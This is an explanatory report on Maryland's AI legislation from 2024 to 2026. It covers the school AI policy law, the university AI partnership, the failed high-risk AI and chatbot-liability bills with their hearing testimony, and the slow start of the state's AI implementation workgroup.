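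School systems must evaluate AI tools with a rubric from the education department. They must also follow the standards that DoIT wrote for state agencies under the 2024 Governance Act, which did not cover public school purchases. DoIT does not, however, have to carry out the review it resisted in 2025.

Legislators arrived at the rubric by gradually moving away from outside approval of tools. Senate Bill 906 would have had the state approve them. As first introduced, Senate Bill 720 instead required Morgan State or another university to help evaluate a list of tools each year and certify that they met state guidelines. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026) shows that the Senate replaced certification with the rubric and made the universities' help available only on request. This is cheaper and gives school systems more freedom, but it leaves each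 system to judge the products it wants to buy. A small system may have nobody with the expertise to question a vendor's account of how its product handles student data.

The education department must train educators and school leaders in how AI works, how to use it in class, how to protect privacy and academic integrity, and how to avoid depending on AI too much. The House version required the department to offer the training during paid professional development time or as a course that counts toward renewing a teaching license. By June 2027, AI literacy must be part of the state's workforce preparation standards and its computer science standards from kindergarten through grade 12. Hester told Nachman (2026, *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*) that students would encounter AI in any career and needed to understand when to trust it.

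A new advisory body, the Maryland AI Education Collaborative, must study how each school system uses AI. It had 26 seats in the Senate's version, about half as many as the task force proposed in 2025. They include places for parents, students, unions and groups representing students with disabilities and multilingual families. By January 1, 2027, the collaborative must recommend a process for keeping the state's content standards up to date on AI. It must report on the use of AI in schools by December 1, 2027, and every year after. However, the provisions creating it expire on May 31, 2028, so only one annual report will be due unless legislators extend the provisions.

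The Maryland Department of Legislative Services estimated the state's cost at $610,100 for fiscal year 2027, less than half the first-year cost of Senate Bill 906. This would cover three positions and $150,000 for outside help to develop the training. Legislators had already budgeted $500,000 on the condition that the bill passed. The estimate excludes local costs. Anne Arundel, Frederick and St. Mary's Counties expected to hire AI specialists, and Montgomery County expected writing a policy in 120 days to take significant work across several departments.

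The Senate passed the bill 41–0 on March 20, 2026. The House amended it and passed it 129–8 on April 13, and the Senate accepted the changes 45–0 the same day, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026). Governor Moore signed it on May 26 as Chapter 634 (LegiScan, *MD SB720*, 2026), and it took effect on June 1. Ebersole's version had passed the House but did not get out of the Senate Rules Committee.

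### How school systems met the deadline

The education department had already drafted its guidance. Route Fifty's *Artificial intelligence is being used in schools* (2025) reported that officials had been working on the language for more than a year. Nachman reported that they presented it to the State Board in February 2026 but waited to release it until they could be sure it complied with the new law. Maryland would therefore probably have had state guidance without the Act. The Act mainly added duties for school systems and money to support them.

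Sources differed on the deadline. In September, *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026), a post on the Maryland Association of Counties' Conduit Street blog, estimated that most systems would have to comply that month. A state education official gave the date as October 22, according to Evangelista's *Maryland school systems develop AI policies ahead of state deadline*. The official's date is more credible because it implies that the department released the guidance on June 24, which fits Nachman's description of it as recent on July 6. On that schedule, much of the 120 days fell during the summer vacation.

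Frederick County's curriculum director told Nachman that the county's policy already met the state guidelines, though the county planned to add an advisory group. Montgomery County used AI mainly to support teachers and monitored student use more closely, while Prince George's County had approved several pilot programs for students. Fannon wanted the state to allow for differences between school systems and warned that finding time for more training could be "tough."

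Anne Arundel County's school board was still discussing a draft policy in the week of the deadline, while parents and teachers urged it to restrict AI in classrooms (Calefati, 2026, *Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI*). The superintendent, Mark Bedell, had promised to listen to families before recommending a policy and was still holding community meetings in mid-November (Calefati, 2026, *Ban it or embrace it?*). Unless the county can rely on an older policy, it missed the deadline by at least several weeks. The version of the bill that left the Senate set no penalty for being late. The delay also had a reasonable cause, since finishing on time would have meant cutting short the county's consultation with families who disagreed about whether students should use AI at all.

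In September, Conduit Street reported that the collaborative did not appear to have met, though its first recommendation was due in less than four months.

### AI in higher education

Moore signed Hester's Senate Bill 597 as Chapter 633 on the same day as the schools bill. It had passed the House 129–2 and the Senate 46–0, according to PRIA's *Maryland Artificial Intelligence Partnership* (2026). The law, published as the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Artificial Intelligence Partnership* (2026), creates a partnership within the University System of Maryland to coordinate work on AI by universities, agencies and businesses. The partnership had to write a strategic plan by December 1, 2026, and must open three pilot centers to help small businesses with AI by December 15, 2027. The law also establishes a fellowship that places students on AI projects in state agencies. A lab to help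 agencies develop and test AI depends on an agreement between the university system and the Department of Budget and Management. Morgan State's Center for Equitable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems will do research when the AI Subcabinet requests it, and must send its findings to both the Subcabinet and Hester's joint committee.

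## AI in private hands: high-risk systems, chatbots and deepfakes

On February 2, 2024, Hester introduced both the AI Governance Act for state agencies and a bill on private employers, Senate Bill 957, *Labor and Employment* (2024). The second bill would have banned employers from using automated tools to screen job applicants or to help set pay and other terms of employment, unless impact assessments found no "high-risk" action, which the bill defined as one likely to cause unlawful discrimination. Employers would have had 30 days after using a tool to tell the affected applicants, so some applicants would have learned about it only after being rejected.

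The Maryland Department of Legislative Services pointed out two practical problems in its note on the cross-filed House Bill 1255. The Maryland Department of Labor said it lacked the expertise to evaluate such tools or decide which uses were high-risk. It would have needed a lawyer and a programmer, at a cost of $162,000 in the first year. The bill also set penalties without giving any agency clear authority to impose them. The bill did not get past its Senate hearing on March 14.

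A 2025 Baltimore Sun story, republished by Government Technology as *Maryland Lawmakers to Weigh AI Regulation Bills in January*, mixed up this bill with a later one. It reported that Hester had raised concerns about job screening "in the last session" and that her bill to prohibit the practice, except under strict conditions, had failed. That description fits Senate Bill 957, but the session fits Senate Bill 936 of 2025, which would have regulated screening software without banning it.

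### What Senate Bill 936 required

Hester introduced *Senate Bill 936* (Maryland General Assembly, 2025) with Senators Gile and Love. The bill defined a high-risk system as one "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision or to be a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions included those on jobs, loans, housing, health care, insurance, education and parole.

The bill placed duties on developers, who build or substantially modify such systems, and on deployers, the businesses that use them to make decisions. From February 2026, it required both to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability.

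Developers had to tell deployers a system's purpose and known limits, how they had tested it and how they had checked its data for bias. They also had to mark AI-generated images, audio and video so that consumers could detect them, with exceptions for content unlikely to mislead anyone. Developers and deployers could gain a presumption of compliance by following a recognized standard, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

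The bill would have required a deployer, such as a retailer using software to rank job applicants, to have a written policy for managing the risk of discrimination and an impact assessment before it first used the software. The retailer would have had to tell applicants that the software would help decide their applications, which personal characteristics it measured and how, and to publish a web page explaining the software's logic and giving the results of the latest assessment. Rejected applicants would have received the main reasons, including how much the software had contributed, and a chance to correct wrong data. In most cases, they could also have appealed to a human reviewer.

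However, the bill defined a consumer as someone acting "only in a personal or household context" and expressly excluded people acting in an employment context. Since every duty to notify or explain was owed to a consumer, job applicants might have received none of these protections. Eric Null (2025) made this argument in *Testimony of Eric Null* for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. A court might have rejected his reading because it would leave the bill's mention of employment decisions with almost no effect, but applicants would have had to win that argument before the law protected them.

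The Attorney General would have enforced the bill, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation and between $1,000 and $10,000 for each willful one. The Attorney General could give a business 45 days to correct a fixable violation. Consumers could sue a deployer, but only after filing a discrimination complaint with a government agency and waiting at least 180 days. The Attorney General's office told the Maryland Department of Legislative Services that it might need as many as 11 new positions, costing up to $1.4 million in the first year. The department's analysts thought the need for extra staff would be unclear until complaints began to arrive.

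### Hester's case and the objections

In her letter to the Senate Finance Committee, *Testimony in Support of SB936* (2025), Hester gave two examples of harm. Michigan had falsely accused more than 34,000 people of fraud through its automated unemployment system, and Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool that discriminated against women.

Both examples show the danger, but neither is a good example of what the bill would have regulated. The bill excluded government bodies, so it would not have applied to a state agency running a system like Michigan's, though the 2024 Governance Act would cover such an agency in Maryland. A tool like Amazon's would harm job applicants, whom the bill's definition of a consumer appeared to leave out.

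Hester told the committee that the draft had "loopholes that would allow industry to not comply with large portions of it" and asked members to consider the amendments that advocacy groups were proposing. She had modeled the bill on one from Virginia. Her letter also describes her work on the steering committee of a bipartisan group of more than 200 state lawmakers, which had discussed AI consumer protection bills between sessions. The joint committee's 2023 panels had recommended minimum standards for private companies and a risk-based approach, but the letter does not mention them, so the multistate group and the Virginia bill are the more direct sources.

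The Maryland General Assembly's witness list for the February 27, 2025, hearing shows that 13 people wanted the bill amended, eight opposed it, and only two besides Hester supported it as written. Neither of those two submitted testimony.

The consumer and labor groups mostly wanted a stronger bill. Consumer Reports' *SB 936 Favorable With Ammendments* (2025) argued that a developer can usually keep quiet when its product fails, while the business using it may not know it is faulty and the person affected may not know it exists. Null warned that a vendor could escape the law by adding a disclaimer such as "Use only with human supervision," because the definition depended on what the vendor intended. He said companies had almost entirely ignored a New York City law on AI in hiring with similar weaknesses. He added that the exemption for AI-enabled video games might cover the game-like tests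 some employers give applicants, which disabled workers had described as inaccessible and discriminatory.

In *Testimony of Crystal Weise* (2025), Weise asked on behalf of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute that the bill cover workers and that independent auditors carry out the impact assessments. The bill as drafted would have had each business assess its own system. Donna Edwards (2025), president of the Maryland State and DC AFL-CIO, also supported the bill if it was amended.

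The Maryland Tech Council supported the bill with amendments, while the Maryland Chamber of Commerce called its disclosure rules burdensome in testimony published by the Maryland General Assembly. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that the bill could cost Maryland businesses millions of dollars. January preferred to strengthen existing civil rights and fair housing laws. That would avoid new paperwork, but it would not help people who never learn that software played a part in rejecting them.

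TechNet (2025) asked for the most detailed changes. It wanted the bill to rule out consumer lawsuits and guarantee 90 days to fix any violation. It also said that marking AI-generated content was not yet technically feasible, which was close to what the joint committee had heard in 2023. Its complaint about confidentiality had some basis in the bill, which let developers withhold trade secrets from their disclosures but gave deployers no such protection, even though deployers had to publish an account of how their systems worked. Null wanted to remove the developers' protection because companies often label ordinary business information as secret.

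The two sides also disagreed about human involvement. The bill counted AI as a "substantial factor" in a decision if it was the main basis, meaning no person had meaningfully reviewed its output, *or* if it could change the outcome. Null and Weise feared that a company could avoid the bill's requirements by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. The second half of the definition would probably have prevented this, since a recommendation can change the outcome even when someone reviews it. TechNet asked the committee to replace "or" with "and," which would have created the loophole Null and Weise described.

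Hester presented amendments at the hearing that would have significantly strengthened the bill, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC also supported a similar House bill from Delegate Lily Qi and, in *(Maryland) H.B. 1331*, praised her for avoiding many of the pitfalls in other states' bills. The legislature passed neither bill.

### The workgroup

TechNet had told the Finance Committee that a workgroup was "the best first step," and the legislature created one, the Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence Implementation, through House Bill 956. Delegate Wilson, who chaired the House Economic Matters Committee, sponsored the bill. Hester did not sponsor it, but she voted for it when the Senate passed it 42–0 on April 4, 2025, according to the Maryland General Assembly. The governor signed it on April 22 (Plural Policy, *HB 956*, 2025).

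The law gives the workgroup seven subjects, most of which Senate Bill 936 had tried to settle:

- regulating AI in decisions that significantly affect people's livelihoods and opportunities
- the duties of developers and deployers concerning employment and privacy
- consumer rights
- how private companies currently use AI
- telling consumers about AI
- the Attorney General's enforcement powers
- the effects of AI on decisions about government benefits

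The House version of the bill gave public-interest groups no seats on the working group. EPIC's *Maryland Legislature Passes AI Working Group Bill After Incorporating Civil Society Feedback* (2025) reports that the Senate added seats for them after civil society organizations objected. The final text, the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 956*, gives seats to academics, people who work with the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, and representatives of civil rights, consumer protection and privacy nonprofits. It gives several industries fewer seats than the original did. EPIC welcomed the change but argued that a study protects nobody from harm unless legislators also pass rules.

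Amendments also moved staffing of the workgroup from DoIT to Hester's earlier research partner, Yelin's center at the University of Maryland, now called the Center for Cyber, Health, and Hazard Strategies (CHHS). The center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Implementation Workgroup Annual Report* (2026) says that CHHS worked with members of the General Assembly to get the role, but does not name them.

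The workgroup did not meet in its first year. The Senate President and the House Speaker must choose its chair jointly, but had not done so by June 30, 2026. CHHS staff were told that without a chair the members could not formally meet or adopt recommendations. The first annual report, due July 1, therefore had no findings on any of the seven subjects. CHHS had used the time to draft bylaws and build a database of AI bills from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. This was useful preparation, but the center had already compared state laws for the joint committee three years earlier.

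The members finally met by video on July 23, 2026, still without a chair. The offices of both presiding officers had agreed to let the meeting go ahead, according to the minutes (CHHS, *Maryland AI Workgroup*, 2026). By then the workgroup had 20 members, 18 of them appointed by the governor. They adopted the bylaws and spent much of the rest of the hour suggesting topics.

Their suggestions covered some of the same topics as the 2025 hearing. Roy Austin, who directs Howard University School of Law's AI initiative, proposed studying the laws of New York, Illinois and Colorado, with a focus on transparency, bias and safety. David Tohn, who runs a software company, wanted to consider lighter duties for small businesses. Loralie Ma, a radiologist, warned against rules that would keep patients from useful tools such as AI that helps detect strokes.

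By its second meeting, on September 30, the workgroup had a chair, Garylene Javier. The agenda, published by CHHS, was mainly about work. Krysten Jenci of Cisco was to speak on workforce issues, and Matthew Kilbane, a technology consultant who had testified on Senate Bill 936, was to speak on AI and labor. The agenda also set aside half an hour for a first discussion of AI safety.

The Maryland State Archives' *Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence Implementation* shows the membership in early November 2026. The Speaker had filled all six seats that office controls, and the appointees included Qi and Donna S. Edwards. The Senate President's six seats, two each for senators, consumer protection nonprofits and cybersecurity experts, were all empty. The Senate had insisted in 2025 that consumer groups be represented, but its President had not appointed anyone to represent them. Neither Hester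 nor any other senator was a member.

The next report is due on July 1, 2027, after the 2027 session ends. Legislators who want the workgroup's advice for that session will have to ask for it earlier.

### Chatbots as products

In February 2026, without waiting for the workgroup, Hester introduced another bill on private AI, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act (*Senate Bill 827*, cross-filed with House Bill 1250). Her 2025 bill had exempted most chatbots as long as the provider's rules prohibited discriminatory or unlawful content. The new bill applied only to chatbots and covered almost all of them, whether or not they helped make important decisions.

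The bill's most far-reaching part treated a chatbot as a product. Ordinary negligence law requires an injured person to prove that a company was careless, but strict liability, which courts often apply to defective products, does not. The bill would have let people sue over a defect in a chatbot's design, manufacture or marketing. A separate provision would have allowed developers and operators to be held strictly liable for "causing injury or harm to a user," without mentioning a defect or defining harm. A company could have read this as making it responsible for any bad outcome of a conversation. For knowing violations, courts could have added punitive damages of up to three times the actual loss.

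The bill also required two kinds of warning that the user was not talking to a human. One would stay on the screen throughout. The other would pop up at the start of a conversation, after every hour of continuous use and whenever the user asked how the chatbot worked, and the user would have to respond to it.

Operators would also have needed a user's consent to train a chatbot on what the user typed, and could not have used conversations to choose advertisements. They would have had to test their chatbots for safety every month and publish the results. They also could not have offered a chatbot "capable of" giving medical, legal or financial advice in violation of state licensing laws. A strict reading of this last rule could have kept many general-purpose assistants out of Maryland, since nearly all of them can answer a medical question.

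If a company knew or should have known that a user was under 13, the bill would have required a parent's written consent to train on the child's messages or process other personal data. This part of the bill did not restrict what a chatbot could discuss with a child, and it did not cover teenagers. For harmful conversations, families would have had to rely on the warnings and the right to sue.

The bill applied the same rules to state and local governments, except for the section on lawsuits and penalties. A county with a chatbot that answered questions about trash collection would have had to show the hourly warnings, run monthly safety tests and publish the findings. *Maryland Lawmakers Eye Potential AI Legislation in 2026* (2025), a post by the Maryland Association of Counties (MACo), noted that local governments were increasingly using AI to improve public services. Counties objected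 to the bill, and these duties seem excessive for a simple information service, especially since the bill treated a question about trash collection the same as a conversation about suicide.

Neither version of the bill advanced in time, but the House passed a narrower measure, House Bill 952. It covered only companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, so it left out a county's information service.

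### Deepfakes, courts and federal law

The legislature passed Hester's Senate Bill 655 of 2025, which would have set up clinics to help courts with AI evidence, but Governor Moore vetoed it. In the same session she introduced Senate Bill 905, cross-filed as House Bill 1425, on identity fraud using AI and deepfakes, according to the Maryland General Assembly. She returned to the subject in 2026 with Senate Bill 8.

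In a well-known Maryland case, a former principal of Pikesville High School alleged in a lawsuit that a fake recording, apparently made with AI, had damaged his reputation by making him seem to deliver a racist rant. Government Technology reported that he lost his job.

Federal law could limit what Maryland does about any of these issues. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate rejected a proposal to freeze state regulation of AI. But a year later CHHS was still monitoring President Trump's executive orders and the possibility that federal law would override state law. TechNet had told Maryland senators that it wanted a single federal framework, so that people would have the same protections wherever they live.
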